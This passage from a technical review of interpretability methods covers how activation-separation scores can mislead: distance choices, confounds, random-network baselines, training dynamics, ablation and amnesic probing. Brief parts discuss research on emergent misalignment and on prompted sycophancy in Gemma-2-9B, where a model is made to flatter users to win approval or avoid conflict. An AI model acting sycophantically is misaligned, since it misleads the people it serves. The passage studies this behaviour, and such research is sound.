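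More recent models differ widely in this respect. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) reports average cosines between prompts of about 0.2 for Llama and Mistral models and 0.8 for Pythia. In *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026), the largest coordinate accounted for 1% to 17% of the variance, depending on the model, averaging 9%.

The choice of distance measure can reverse a result. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) correlates distances between activations with how evil a model's behaviour was. For Gemma 3 and a dataset of insecure code, the correlation was positive with Euclidean distance and negative with cosine distance. In one of these comparisons, the activations had an average length of about 62,000 and their lengths varied widely, but their directions hardly varied, with cosines between 0.95 and 0.99. Euclidean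 distance therefore mostly measured differences in length.

The usual remedy is to standardise the activations by subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. In the example above, this brings *d*′ back to almost 3. Timkey and van Schijndel compared several remedies by how well the resulting distances between words agreed with human judgements of similarity, and standardising worked best. Subtracting the mean alone wasn't enough in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet.

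Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, tested when a remedy is needed, using 19 models that turn sentences into vectors. The larger the share of a model's variance in the coordinate with the most variance, the worse cosine similarity did than measures that use only the rank order of the coordinates (rank correlation 0.86). GPT-2 was the extreme case, with 41% of the variance in one coordinate. Parupudi then removed the ten directions with the most variance from each model. In the nine models with dominant coordinates, this raised the average correlation between cosine similarity and human labels from 0.32 to 0.42 and shrank the advantage of the best alternative measure by 87%. Removing ten random directions shrank it by only 10%. In the other ten models, removing the top directions made cosine similarity slightly worse, because those directions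 carried useful information.

A correction can also raise the overall correlation while lowering the correlations that matter. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) compares a language model's activations for 169 demographic groups with survey data. Subtracting the mean activation raised the overall correlation from 0.19 to 0.30 but lowered it within each of the three kinds of group checked, such as combinations of age and political party. The study relied only on comparisons within a kind, so it did not subtract the mean.

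Whitening, a more thorough correction, rescales the activations along their principal directions so that all directions have the same variance and none are correlated. In *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026), whitening lowered the average cosine between random GPT-2 vectors from 0.997 to near zero. But it magnifies directions in which the activations barely vary, which may contain mostly noise. *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* (2026) shows this for the image model CLIP, where the leading directions' share of the squared length fell from 66% to 12%. No correction is safe in every model, so it makes sense to compute a score with and without one and check whether the conclusion changes, which would mean that it depends on a few directions.

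### Gaps that come from something other than the concept

Anything that differs on average between the concept set and the baseline set can move the centroids apart. Suppose polite requests average 20 words and neutral ones 12, and each extra word shifts the activation slightly in some direction. The difference-of-means vector is then the effect of politeness plus eight times the effect of one extra word. More data won't remove this confound. Held-out requests from the same source will contain it too, and a permutation test will correctly detect that the two sets differ.

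Small differences in the form of a text can change its activations substantially. In *Latent Undertow* (2026), a single typo rotated the activation at the affected token by 43 to 56 degrees on average, compared with 34.6 degrees between different prompts. If the concept set came from a web forum and the baseline from edited articles, typos could account for much of the gap. Timkey and van Schijndel found that rogue dimensions respond especially to full stops and to the first position in the text. A researcher who records activations at the last token could therefore get a large gap just because one set ends in full stops and the other doesn't.

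Vocabulary is harder to deal with because it is often tied to the concept. Henry found regions of separation in the first two recorded layers, mostly for concepts with strong verbal cues. This was probably because activations in those layers still mostly reflected individual words, although a direct comparison with the models' token vectors didn't confirm it. The confound can also be a second concept. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) explain in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* that if the French texts in a dataset are disproportionately about men, a probe for French can also pick up information about gender.

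A matched baseline removes the differences that the researcher can identify. For each 20-word polite request about deleting an article, the baseline would contain a neutral request of similar length on the same subject. If matching is impractical, the researcher can compute the score separately for narrow length ranges or single topics. In multiple-choice questions like Braun's, the researcher can also balance the answer letters, so that the answer showing the behaviour is "A" in half of the questions and "B" in the other half. The effect of the letter then cancels out of the centroids, though it still adds to the spread.

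Researchers can also measure the confound by itself, for instance by comparing long neutral requests with short neutral ones. If the activations for these two groups differ as much as those for polite and neutral requests, and in the same direction, length may explain most of the result. These checks only cover confounds that someone has thought of. Matching requests by length can also change the concept, since polite requests may be long because politeness takes extra words.

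Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks for a related problem, in which a probe scores well by memorising individual words. In a typical experiment, a probe predicts a word's part of speech from its activation. Since most words are nearly always the same part of speech, the probe can score well by memorising the usual answer for each word. The control task gives each word a random label and keeps it for every occurrence, so that "table" might always be a 1 and "run" always a 0. A probe can do well on this task only by memorising the labels. Ordinary shuffling doesn't test for memorisation, because it can give two occurrences of "table" different labels, which leaves no consistent label to memorise. Testing on held-out sentences doesn't detect it either if they contain the same words.

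Selectivity is the score on the real task minus the score on the control task, which uses random labels. If a probe reached 95% on parts of speech and 85% on random labels, its selectivity would be 10 points, and most of its apparent success could have come from recognising words. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) used this measure for 12 properties of text, including parts of speech and named entities. They drew the random labels from the same distribution as the real ones, so that neither task was easier just because one label was more common. For properties of two or three consecutive words, they assigned one random label to each pair or triple.

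Control tasks fit whole requests less well, because most requests occur only once. A researcher could give random labels to groups, such as all requests from the same editor, and check whether the probe can learn them. A control task also can't detect a difference in length between polite and neutral requests, so it doesn't replace a matched baseline.

### Distances that change while the outputs stay the same

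Multiplying the second coordinate of the round clouds by ten lowers *S* from 3 to 0.42, like the stretching in the earlier example. But if the next layer divides its weights for that coordinate by ten, it computes exactly what it did before. In general, for any invertible matrix *D*,

*h*′ = *Dh* and *W*′ = *WD*⁻¹ give *W*′*h*′ = *Wh*

so the new network gives the same output for every input, even though its activations lie at different distances.

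In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) made such changes in small image classifiers. In a network trained on the CIFAR-10 image collection, a matrix that stretched some directions 20 times as much as others changed the nearest neighbour of 37% of the images. None of the predicted classes changed.

The Mahalanobis distance doesn't change under any such transformation, because the covariance matrix changes along with the centroids and the two effects cancel. In practice, researchers add a small constant to make the distance computable, and the effects then no longer cancel exactly. The best accuracy that a linear probe could reach also stays the same, but Euclidean distance, cosine similarity, *S*, the silhouette and *d*′ along the difference-of-means direction can all change.

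How much rescaling can distort a separation score depends on the architecture. Many image classifiers use units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying such a unit's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten makes its activation ten times larger but leaves the network's output unchanged. A separation score that depends on the scale of each unit can therefore change when the network's behavior does not.

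Language models allow much less freedom to change coordinates. All layers share the residual stream, so a change of coordinates at one layer has to carry through to the others. The linear weights could compensate for any such change, but most layers also normalise the activation before using it. A common method, RMSNorm, divides the activation by the root mean square of its coordinates. Rotating the activation doesn't change that number, but stretching it in one direction does.

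Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, worked out which rotations and reflections of the activations can preserve a model's output. Because RMSNorm multiplies each coordinate by its own learned factor, one can generally only reorder the coordinates and flip their signs. LayerNorm, an older method that also subtracts the average of the coordinates, allows only reorderings and a flip of all signs at once. In seven models, permitted changes altered the output scores by at most 0.00013, whereas flipping individual signs in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, altered them by more than 100.

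Moving the learned factors into the neighbouring weights makes any rotation possible, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) shows algebraically. The same holds for LayerNorm once it is rewritten as RMSNorm, as *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) explains.

The objection is much weaker for the middle layers of a language model than the general formula suggests. Rotations, reorderings and sign flips preserve all distances and angles, and therefore every score in the table. One exception is that doubling everything in the residual stream would double Euclidean distances with practically no effect on the output, because the normalisation cancels it. Another is that a rotation can spread one rogue dimension over many coordinates, so the effect of standardising depends on the coordinates in use. Parupudi checked for this by using the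 direction with the most variance instead of the largest coordinate, and the results were nearly the same.

The objection applies fully at the last step of a language model, where the score of a token *y* is *λ* · *γ*(*y*), with *λ* the final activation and *γ*(*y*) the token's weight vector. Park and colleagues point out that one can transform all the *γ* vectors by an invertible matrix and undo this in *λ*, leaving every score the same. The training objective depends only on the resulting probabilities, so it does not favour either version. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* partly defends the use of ordinary distances. In a simplified model of language, gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts the weights in training) can favour solutions in which independent concepts are nearly at right angles.

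Park and colleagues instead proposed a different way of measuring. Two concepts are causally separable if one can vary either without the other, as with language and gender in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". A causal inner product is one that puts the directions of all such concepts at right angles. To estimate it, they use the covariance of the token vectors over the whole vocabulary, Cov(*γ*):

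⟨*γ*₁, *γ*₂⟩ = *γ*₁ᵀ Cov(*γ*)⁻¹ *γ*₂

The matching distance between two final activations has a simple meaning. Its square is

(*λ*₁ − *λ*₀)ᵀ Cov(*γ*) (*λ*₁ − *λ*₀)

which is the variance, across all tokens, of the change in score from *λ*₀ to *λ*₁. Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens with vectors (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 0). Moving the activation by (3, 0) changes their scores by 3, −3 and 0, a distance of about 2.4. Moving it by (0, 3) changes no score, so the distance is zero. A change of coordinates that leaves the scores alone also leaves this distance alone.

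*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* challenges the evidence for the causal inner product. The post repeated a later experiment that used the same transformation, but with categories of random objects such as toasters and penguins, with opposites such as joy and sadness, and with token vectors from an untrained model. Nearly everything was at right angles, as expected of most vectors in a space with so many dimensions. Right angles between concepts are therefore weak evidence that the measure captures their meaning. Despite this criticism, the distance between activations still correctly measures how much the token scores differ.

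However, that distance is useful only in a narrow range of cases. The method defines a concept by pairs of single tokens, and according to the post, sycophancy and truthfulness can't be defined this way. The token vectors also act only on the final activation. A difference at layer 15 of 32 that would barely change the scores if the model stopped there may still affect the output through the remaining 17 layers.

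## Does separation show that the network has learned the concept?

A researcher may match the lengths of polite and neutral requests, standardise the activations, score held-out data, and still find the two groups' activations well separated. To attribute that separation to training, the researcher also needs to know how much of it an untrained network would produce.

### What random layers keep

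An untrained network has the same layers as a trained one, but with random weights. One might expect it to scramble its input, and mostly it doesn't. A layer typically multiplies its input by a weight matrix *W* and then applies a simple non-linear function. If *W* has *m* rows, and its entries are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1/*m*, then for any two inputs *x* and *y*

average of ‖*Wx* − *Wy*‖² = ‖*x* − *y*‖²

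where the average runs over all such matrices. With hundreds of rows, nearly every individual matrix comes close to this average, so inputs that start far apart stay far apart. The non-linear function distorts the distances but rarely erases them.

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, measured how much information about an image survives in two untrained image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet-50. They drew objects that varied in shape, texture and colour, and trained linear probes on the networks' activations. The probes decoded colour perfectly from AlexNet's last convolutional layer, and decoded shape and texture better than chance. A second set of images showed a large letter made of copies of a small one. Probes on the same layer identified the large letter and the small letter each more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% for guessing.

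Results for language models are similar. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares the trained BERT model with 100 copies whose weights are random, using probes to classify 1,000 sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Probes on the trained model did much better than guessing at every layer, but their results were not statistically distinguishable from those of probes on the random copies at any layer. The probes on the random copies probably used vocabulary, just as they could use the word "please" to identify polite requests.

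The test itself is simple. If *B* is the number of random networks, then

*p* = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (*B* + 1)

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. Shuffling the labels tests whether the two sets differ at all, and randomising the weights tests whether training contributed to the difference. For parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers passed the random-weights test. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already in the token vectors.

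Those token vectors are also learned in training, which complicates the comparison. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) reports that probes could detect concepts such as ambition in Llama-3-8B from the average of the input's token vectors, before any layer had processed them. *The Signs Were Always There* (Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang, 2026) tested a classifier that used only the signs of the numbers in a vector to pick out the words belonging to 175 categories, such as animals or emotions. In Gemma 3-4B, it worked almost perfectly on both the token vectors and the vectors at layer 26. For concepts defined by single words, then, separation deep in a model may show only that the token vectors were already separated.

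To find out what the layers added, a researcher should therefore compare the trained network with one whose layers are randomised, and treat the token vectors the same way in both. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) does this for the task of identifying who did what to whom in a sentence. It fits the token vectors and the output layer to the task in both networks, so they differ only in whether the layers in between have pre-trained or random weights.

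Probes are sometimes much more accurate on a trained network than on an untrained one. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) used probes to read a signal injected at the input to a 32-billion-parameter language model. Their accuracy rose from 18.3% before training to 76.9% after 8.4 billion tokens. When the signal was twice as strong, accuracy before training was 30.5%. A more conspicuous concept is easier to read even from an untrained network, so each concept needs its own untrained baseline.

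### Familiar pictures and contested tweets

Ponde and colleagues directly tested whether separation reflects how well a network has learned a concept. They began with two classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and 100 images each of cats, dogs and cars. Images of the same class lay closer together than images of different classes, and cats lay closer to dogs than to cars.

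Ponde and colleagues then tested two subjects that are not ImageNet classes: microscopy images and rangoli, a South Asian art form of geometric and floral floor patterns. For each subject, they averaged the activations of reference images and rescaled the result to sum to one, giving a typical activation pattern. They rescaled each test image's activations the same way and computed their Kullback–Leibler divergence from that pattern. The divergences were much larger for rangoli and microscopy images than for cats, dogs and cars. The classifiers' labels were also more scattered for the unfamiliar subjects. After the researchers merged related labels, such as breeds of cat, the five most common labels covered 37–63% of the images of each unfamiliar subject, compared with 89–99% for the familiar ones.

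The result for the familiar classes is what one would expect from training that pulls each class towards its centroid. The result for the unfamiliar subjects is harder to interpret. Two rangoli may look less alike than two cats. If so, even an untrained network would scatter the rangoli more, but Ponde and colleagues did not test one. Widely scattered activations can also lie far from those of every other class, so a probe might still easily distinguish rangoli from other pictures.

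The same method distinguished Indian from Turkish street scenes but not sleeping from standing cats. The difference between sleeping and standing cats is easy to see in the images, but it barely showed in the activations. It had no bearing on the training labels.

The text experiment compared three pairs of subjects, with 100 sentences per subject. The pairs were meant to range from obviously different to contested: computer science versus Shakespeare, information security versus the theory of computation, and hateful versus non-hateful tweets about the 2020 US election. The cosine ratio below is the between-to-within ratio (1 means no separation), and *p* comes from shuffling the labels.

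| Pair | Model | Cosine ratio | Covariance difference | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science / Shakespeare | GPT-OSS-20B | 1.41 | 1.24 | < 0.001 |
| | BERT | 1.49 | 1.27 | < 0.001 |
| Information security / theory of computation | GPT-OSS-20B | 1.36 | 1.27 | < 0.001 |
| | BERT | 1.51 | 1.20 | < 0.001 |
| Hateful / non-hateful tweets | GPT-OSS-20B | 1.01 | 0.42 | 0.025 |
| | BERT | 1.01 | 0.49 | 0.130 |

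Ponde and colleagues conclude that separation weakens as concepts become harder for people to tell apart. The tweets fit this conclusion, but the two academic pairs fit it only in GPT-OSS-20B. In BERT, the two branches of computer science score slightly higher than computer science and Shakespeare. The pairs also differ in more than ambiguity. "Brevity is the soul of wit" and a textbook definition of an algorithm have different vocabulary and style, whereas all the tweets came from one platform and one election. Matching the source strengthens the tweet comparison, but it also means that the contested pair had the fewest superficial differences.

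They also put an instruction before each tweet to classify it as hate speech or not, and again averaged over the tweet's own tokens. This did not bring out a difference. In GPT-OSS-20B the covariance difference fell from 0.42 to 0.39, perhaps because the shared instruction made all the activations more alike.

### Is a concept missing if the centroids nearly coincide?

A ratio of 1.01 looks like proof that the models don't represent hate speech, but it is compatible with almost any degree of decodability. If all activations have about the same length, cosine distance is proportional to squared Euclidean distance. When both sets have total variance *V* and their centroids differ by Δ, the ratio is then

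(2*V* + ‖Δ‖²) / 2*V* = 1 + ‖Δ‖² / 2*V*

A ratio of 1.012, the unrounded figure for the tweets, means that ‖Δ‖² is 2.4% of *V*. How easily a probe could use such a gap depends on how many directions share the variance. If *r* directions share it equally, then

*d*′ = √(0.024 × *r*)

If the clouds are bell-shaped, a threshold halfway between the centroids would sort about 60% of tweets correctly with 10 directions, 78% with 100 and 99% with 1,000. With 100 tweets per set, the ratio could also be 1.012 by chance even if the true gap is zero. The covariance test doesn't show whether the two sets can be separated, because two clouds of identical shape can be perfectly separable.

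Ponde and colleagues did not try a supervised probe scored on held-out tweets, which would have been the obvious check. They say classification may still be possible without separation. They looked only at the last layer, where an autoregressive model such as GPT-OSS-20B prepares its next token.

*Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025) applies linear probes to models that turn a text into a single vector. On one of four datasets, a probe on the model NV-Embed came within two percentage points of a fine-tuned version of the same model and beat a fine-tuned version of another model, E5, by about three points. On two other datasets, the fine-tuned E5 beat the probe. *HatePrototypes* (2025) classifies texts by their similarity to class centroids and needs as few as 50 examples per class, but it takes the centroids from models already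 fine-tuned to detect hate speech.

So some general-purpose models make hate speech linearly decodable. It is still unknown whether GPT-OSS-20B does so for the election tweets, though the low ratio is weak evidence that it doesn't.

### Watching a concept form during training

Comparing a trained network with an untrained one shows whether decodability rose, but not when it rose or whether the training objective was related to the concept at the time. Wang and colleagues addressed both questions in November 2026. They measured the decodability of 12 concepts at 19 checkpoints (saved snapshots) of two Pythia language models, with 410 million and 1 billion parameters, from the first training step to step 143,000. Five concepts were statistics of how often words or word sequences occur, four were grammatical, such as part of speech, and three concerned meaning, such as whether a word names a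 person or a place.

The new measure, Concept Energy, uses the gradient of the training loss. The loss is large when the model gives the correct next token a low probability. Its gradient *g* with respect to an activation is the vector of rates at which the loss changes as each number in the activation changes. If the loss is sensitive to changes along a concept's directions, much of *g* will lie along them.

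The calculation has three steps. First, the weights of a linear probe for the concept define a subspace of *k* directions, and the matrix *U* holds *k* unit vectors at right angles that span it. The share of the squared gradient inside the subspace is

*π* = Σ ‖*U*ᵀ*g*‖² / Σ ‖*g*‖²

summed over many positions in many texts. Next, because a random subspace of the same size in *d* dimensions would capture *k*/*d* on average, Wang and colleagues compute

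engagement = log₂(*π* / (*k*/*d*))

The Concept Energy is the real probe's engagement minus that of a control probe trained on random labels for the same words. Suppose a concept has 10 directions in a space of 1,000, so its subspace would capture 1% of the squared gradient by chance. If the real probe's subspace captures 8% and the control's captures 2%, their engagements are 3 and 1, and the Concept Energy is 2.

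During the first 32 steps, Concept Energy in the larger model hovered near zero, and 59% of the measurements were positive. From step 64 on, 90% were positive. The first clear peak in Concept Energy usually came before the steepest rise in decodability. In the smaller model, the peak came first for 11 of the 12 concepts and coincided with the rise for part of speech. In the larger model, it came first for nine concepts, coincided with the rise for two, and came after it for part of speech.

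Whether Concept Energy comes before decodability depends heavily on which peak is used. Nearly half of the curves for individual layers have more than one peak, and picking the earliest makes Concept Energy more likely to come first. With the highest peak, it came first for eight concepts in the smaller model and seven in the larger. Wang and colleagues also tried the step by which half of the total positive Concept Energy had accumulated. By that measure, it came first for only four concepts in each model, while five coincided and three had the reverse order. There is therefore better evidence that the loss is sensitive to these concepts for much of training than that this sensitivity precedes decodability.

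Two comparisons with the models' outputs give more direct evidence about learning. For the agreement of verbs with their subjects ("the keys are", not "the key are"), decodability in the smaller model rose fastest around step 297 and Concept Energy first peaked around step 357, too close together to tell which came first. The model's preference for grammatical sentences didn't improve fastest until around step 1,414. Researchers who relied on the probe alone would have dated the learning of agreement much too early, if learning is judged by what the model could do with it.

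The other comparison concerns the overall frequency of each token. Early in training, the models' predictions came to resemble these frequencies, most closely at step 256 in the smaller model and step 128 in the larger. The predictions then moved away from them as the models used more context, but token frequency stayed highly decodable. Wang and colleagues warn against citing Concept Energy as evidence that a model uses a concept, because showing this would require interventions such as ablation.

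### When several features compete

Training can also reduce decodability. When Hermann and Lampinen trained their classifiers to name one property of an object, such as its shape, that property became more decodable than in the untrained network. The other properties became less decodable, though they stayed above chance. For a property irrelevant to the task, a fall below the untrained level is an expected result of successful learning.

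However, training could make a feature less decodable even when it predicted the label. In some training sets, shape and colour each predicted the label perfectly, but the networks favoured colour, and shape became less decodable at some layers of AlexNet than it had been before training. In a simpler network, an easily computed feature that predicted the label correctly 80% of the time displaced a harder one that did so 90% of the time. The harder feature was reliably decodable only when the network relied on it.

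These experiments used small, artificial datasets, and a later study had more encouraging results. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) examined classifiers that rely on a spurious cue, which accompanies the right answer in the training data but doesn't determine it. In the Waterbirds dataset, 95% of the water birds appear against water and 95% of the land birds against land. A ResNet-50 trained on these images got only 73.8% right in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. When the researchers put the same birds on plain grey, the figure rose to 93.7%, so the network had kept the information about the birds. Retraining only the last layer on balanced data fixed most of the errors on the original images.

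The network kept information about birds, but evidently learned most of it from earlier training rather than from these images. It had started from weights trained on ImageNet, which contains many birds. With those weights and only the last layer trained on Waterbirds, accuracy in the worst combination was already 88.7%, compared with 92.9% for the full procedure. Without ImageNet it was 53.9%. In a much larger set of celebrity photographs, where the task was to recognise blond hair and sex was the spurious cue, the method reached 85.0% without ImageNet.

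Another of their experiments used images with a simple digit on top and a harder picture below. When the digit always matched the label in training, the classifiers ignored the lower picture and got every conflicting image in the worst group wrong. Probes could still classify the lower picture accurately in two of three datasets. As a control, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on the top digits alone and then fitted a new last layer to the full images. In one of the two datasets where probes did well, both halves were digits, and the probe reached 99% accuracy while the control reached about 92%. In the other, the lower half showed clothing and the control did about as well as the probe, so the probe's success there is no evidence that the network had learned anything about clothing.

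The disagreement with Hermann and Lampinen is smaller than it looks, because a small number of exceptions can be enough for a network to learn the harder feature. Results on all three datasets beat the control when the spurious cue failed in as few as 1% of the training images. Later work limited the practical claim: in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied the method to medical data and found that it can improve worst-group accuracy but remains susceptible to spurious cues.

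### Simple features take up more room

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) removed the competition by training networks to report each feature through a separate output. In the basic experiment, the input was a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one of them, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four others was odd. The network learned to report both perfectly on new inputs, and each feature mattered equally to its output.

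The easy feature nevertheless accounted for over 50% of the variance in the activations just before the output, and the hard one for around 5%, according to a follow-up paper, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025). For two equally common classes, the class accounts for ‖Δ‖²/4 of the total variance, and the rest is spread within the classes. Shares of 50% and 5% therefore give a spread-normalised distance *S* of 2.0 for the easy feature and 0.46 for the hard one, although the network computes both without error.

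Part of the reason is that networks learn easy features first. When Lampinen and colleagues trained a network on the hard feature before adding the easy one, the gap shrank but did not disappear. Hard features can also be computed in several ways, which spreads their variance over more directions. Frequency also matters, since features present in 10% of the training examples took up less variance than equally difficult features present in half.

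The bias towards simple features is not universal. ResNets trained to report the colour, texture and shape of objects devoted the most variance to shape, although they learned colour more easily. Most of these experiments used small networks and artificial data, but Lampinen and colleagues cite Fel and colleagues (2024), who found similar biases in larger models trained on more natural data.

The easy feature was also at least 98% decodable from the network before training, whereas the hard one had to be learned. If the four numbers are independent and equally often zero and one, inputs with odd and even sums have the same centroid and covariance matrix, so every score based on those quantities starts at zero. The feature with the larger final separation therefore needed hardly any learning. Ranking concepts by their separation in a finished network would reverse the order of how much training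 contributed to each. Comparing each concept's separation with its level before training would avoid this error.

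## Can a concept be clearly separated and still not be used?

A network can learn to separate a concept clearly in its activations and still produce the same output whether or not the concept is present. This can happen because separation scores describe the activations at one layer, while the output also depends on how later layers process them.

### What the later layers respond to

Suppose the rest of the network computes a number *f* from the activation *h*, such as the score of one token. Moving the activation by a small displacement *δ* changes that number by about

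*f*(*h* + *δ*) − *f*(*h*) ≈ ∇*f*(*h*) · *δ*

The gradient ∇*f*(*h*) lists how fast *f* changes as each number in *h* changes. A separation score contains no information about the gradient, which depends on the weights of the later layers.

In the example with the round clouds, the displacement is (3, 0). If a later layer computes (1, 0) · *h*, its average output is 3 higher for concept inputs than for baseline inputs. If it computes (0, 1) · *h*, the two averages are the same. The activations are identical in both cases, so every separation score is too.

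In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) use the term "behavioural null-space" for the displacements that leave the output unchanged. For a single weight matrix *W*, these are the vectors *v* with *Wv* = 0. A matrix that turns 4,096 numbers into 1,000 has at least 3,096 independent directions of this kind. A language model's residual stream has fewer such directions, because many components take their input from it, and a direction has no effect only if it changes none of their outputs.

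The formula is reliable only for small displacements, and the gap between two centroids may not be small. Suppose a unit outputs zero until the first number exceeds 2, and outputs the excess after that. Its gradient at the baseline centroid is zero, so the formula gives no change in output. But moving to the concept centroid raises the first number from 0 to 3 and the output from 0 to 1. Using the average gradient along the line between the centroids makes the formula exact. Here that average is 1/3, which gives the correct change of 1/3 × 3 = 1.

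In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) studied a network that summarises each event in the IceCube neutrino detector as 256 numbers. A small network on top, called a head, uses these numbers to compute the direction the neutrino came from. The numbers also contained information about the brightness of the event and the quality of the signal, but removing those features, singly or in groups, left the predicted direction essentially unchanged.

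The researchers then kept the 256 numbers fixed and trained another head to predict the size of the error in the direction. This head did depend on brightness and quality. The direction head's only input is these 256 numbers, so the information could not have reached it by another route. The direction head did respond to its input in general, since replacing all 256 numbers with their averages moved the predicted direction by 56 degrees on average.

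### Spare copies

If removing a concept from the activations doesn't change the output, the network may not use the concept, or it may have another copy. Suppose two coordinates are both 3 for polite requests and 0 for neutral ones, and a later unit outputs the larger of the two. Setting either coordinate to zero leaves the output for a polite request at 3, so each copy looks useless when tested alone, but setting both to zero lowers the output to 0. A sign of such backups is that removing them together does more damage than the separate removals combined.

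The copies can be in different activations. In a language model, the words of the request remain available at earlier positions, so an attention module in a later layer can read the information again.

Within a single activation, removing the difference-of-means direction makes the centroids coincide, but removing a probe's direction usually leaves a gap between them. The best linear probe for the tilted clouds in the earlier example has a *d*′ of 4.37. Removing its direction leaves the clouds differing along the remaining direction, with a *d*′ of about 1.

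### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) turned ablation into a systematic test of whether a network uses a property that a probe can decode. They trained a linear probe for the property, removed its directions from the activations, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until no probe beat always guessing the most common label by more than one percentage point. Then they ran the rest of the network on the changed activations and measured how much worse it did at its own task.

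They applied this to the last layer of BERT, a model that predicts words. In the main experiment, the word to be predicted was visible in the input, and BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly before anything was removed. Each activation has 768 numbers.

| Property | Probe accuracy (guessing) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
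| Syntactic relation | 76% (11%) | 738 | 7% | 12% |
| Part of speech, fine | 90% (13%) | 585 | 12% | 56% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92% (32%) | 264 | 62% | 90% |
| Named entity | 94% (86%) | 133 | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% (59%) | 36 | 94% | 94% |
| End of a phrase | 83% (59%) | 22 | 94% | 94% |

Phrase boundaries and coarse part of speech were both easy to decode. Removing phrase boundaries did not reduce the model's accuracy, but removing coarse part of speech reduced it by 32 percentage points. Removing the same number of random directions reduced it by only about 4.

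The random control matters most for syntactic relations. Removing them took out nearly the whole activation and severely reduced accuracy, but removing the same number of random directions did almost as much damage. Elazar and colleagues also gave the removed label back to the network and retrained the final step. This restored about 77% of the lost accuracy for syntactic relations and at least 98% for part of speech and named entities, so the damage for those two came mainly from losing the property itself.

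Probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal across the six properties. This is limited evidence that the two are unrelated, because only a very strong correlation would have been detectable with so few properties.

The result for phrase boundaries also applies only to the last layer. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word that BERT had to predict and removed phrase boundaries from middle layers instead, word prediction got worse, so BERT may have finished using them by the last layer. Later layers could also recover removed information. With the word visible, removing coarse part of speech from any of the first seven layers lowered the accuracy of probes on later layers by only 6 to 13 points.

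### Three kinds of sycophancy

Jain and colleagues found a similar mismatch in the language model Gemma-2-9B. They wrote 948 situations that put social pressure on the model to agree with someone, and ran each one with four different descriptions of the character the model should play. Three characters were sycophantic, one to keep harmony, one to win approval and one to avoid conflict, and the fourth was neutral. At layer 18, a clustering algorithm without access to the labels sorted the activations into the four conditions with no errors. The separation scores also peaked at that layer.

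To test whether the model used these differences, the researchers removed the 32 main directions in which each sycophantic character's activations differed from the neutral ones. They measured how much this changed the next-token probabilities and subtracted the change from removing random directions. They then divided the result by the corresponding figure for setting the whole layer's output to zero. A score of 1 would mean that the 32 directions accounted for the layer's entire effect.

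| Layer | Silhouette | Removal score: harmony | Approval | Conflict avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.138 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 18 | 0.365 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| 22 | 0.266 | 0.063 | 0.008 | 0.012 |
| 26 | 0.162 | 0.034 | 0.011 | 0.044 |
| 30 | 0.142 | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.006 |

Removing the directions had its largest effects four to eight layers after separation peaked. A researcher who chose the layer with the best separation would have seen almost no effect from removing them there.

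Adding directions had a much larger effect. At layer 18, Jain and colleagues added each character's average shift along its eight main directions to runs with the neutral character. This reproduced 98% of the change in behaviour for approval-seeking, 86% for harmony and 40% for conflict avoidance. Only the approval-seeking figure is dependable, with a standard deviation of 34 percentage points compared with around 230 for the other two.

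Jain and colleagues attribute the contrast between adding and removing the directions to redundancy. That is plausible, especially since they removed the directions only at the last token, so later layers could still draw on the character description in the prompt. But the two scores aren't directly comparable, because the score for adding is a share of the difference between two characters, while the score for removing is a share of the damage from wiping out a whole layer, which may be far larger. A removal score of 0.06 could therefore still be a substantial part of the difference between a harmony-seeking answer and a neutral one.

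Some of their evidence for redundancy suggests the opposite. They call two attention heads (the separate units of an attention module) redundant if removing both changes the output less than the sum of the changes from removing each alone. But if the heads back each other up, removing both should change the output more than that sum, as in the example with two copies of politeness. This pattern appears in a pair they call synergistic, heads 3 and 9 of layer 22, whose joint effect was 1.7 times the sum.

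The characters were much harder to tell apart by reading the model's answers. GPT-4o-mini classified each answer as coming from one of five characters, including an anti-sycophantic one, and was right 57.8% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. It correctly classified 72% of the approval-seeking answers but only 19% of the conflict-avoiding ones.

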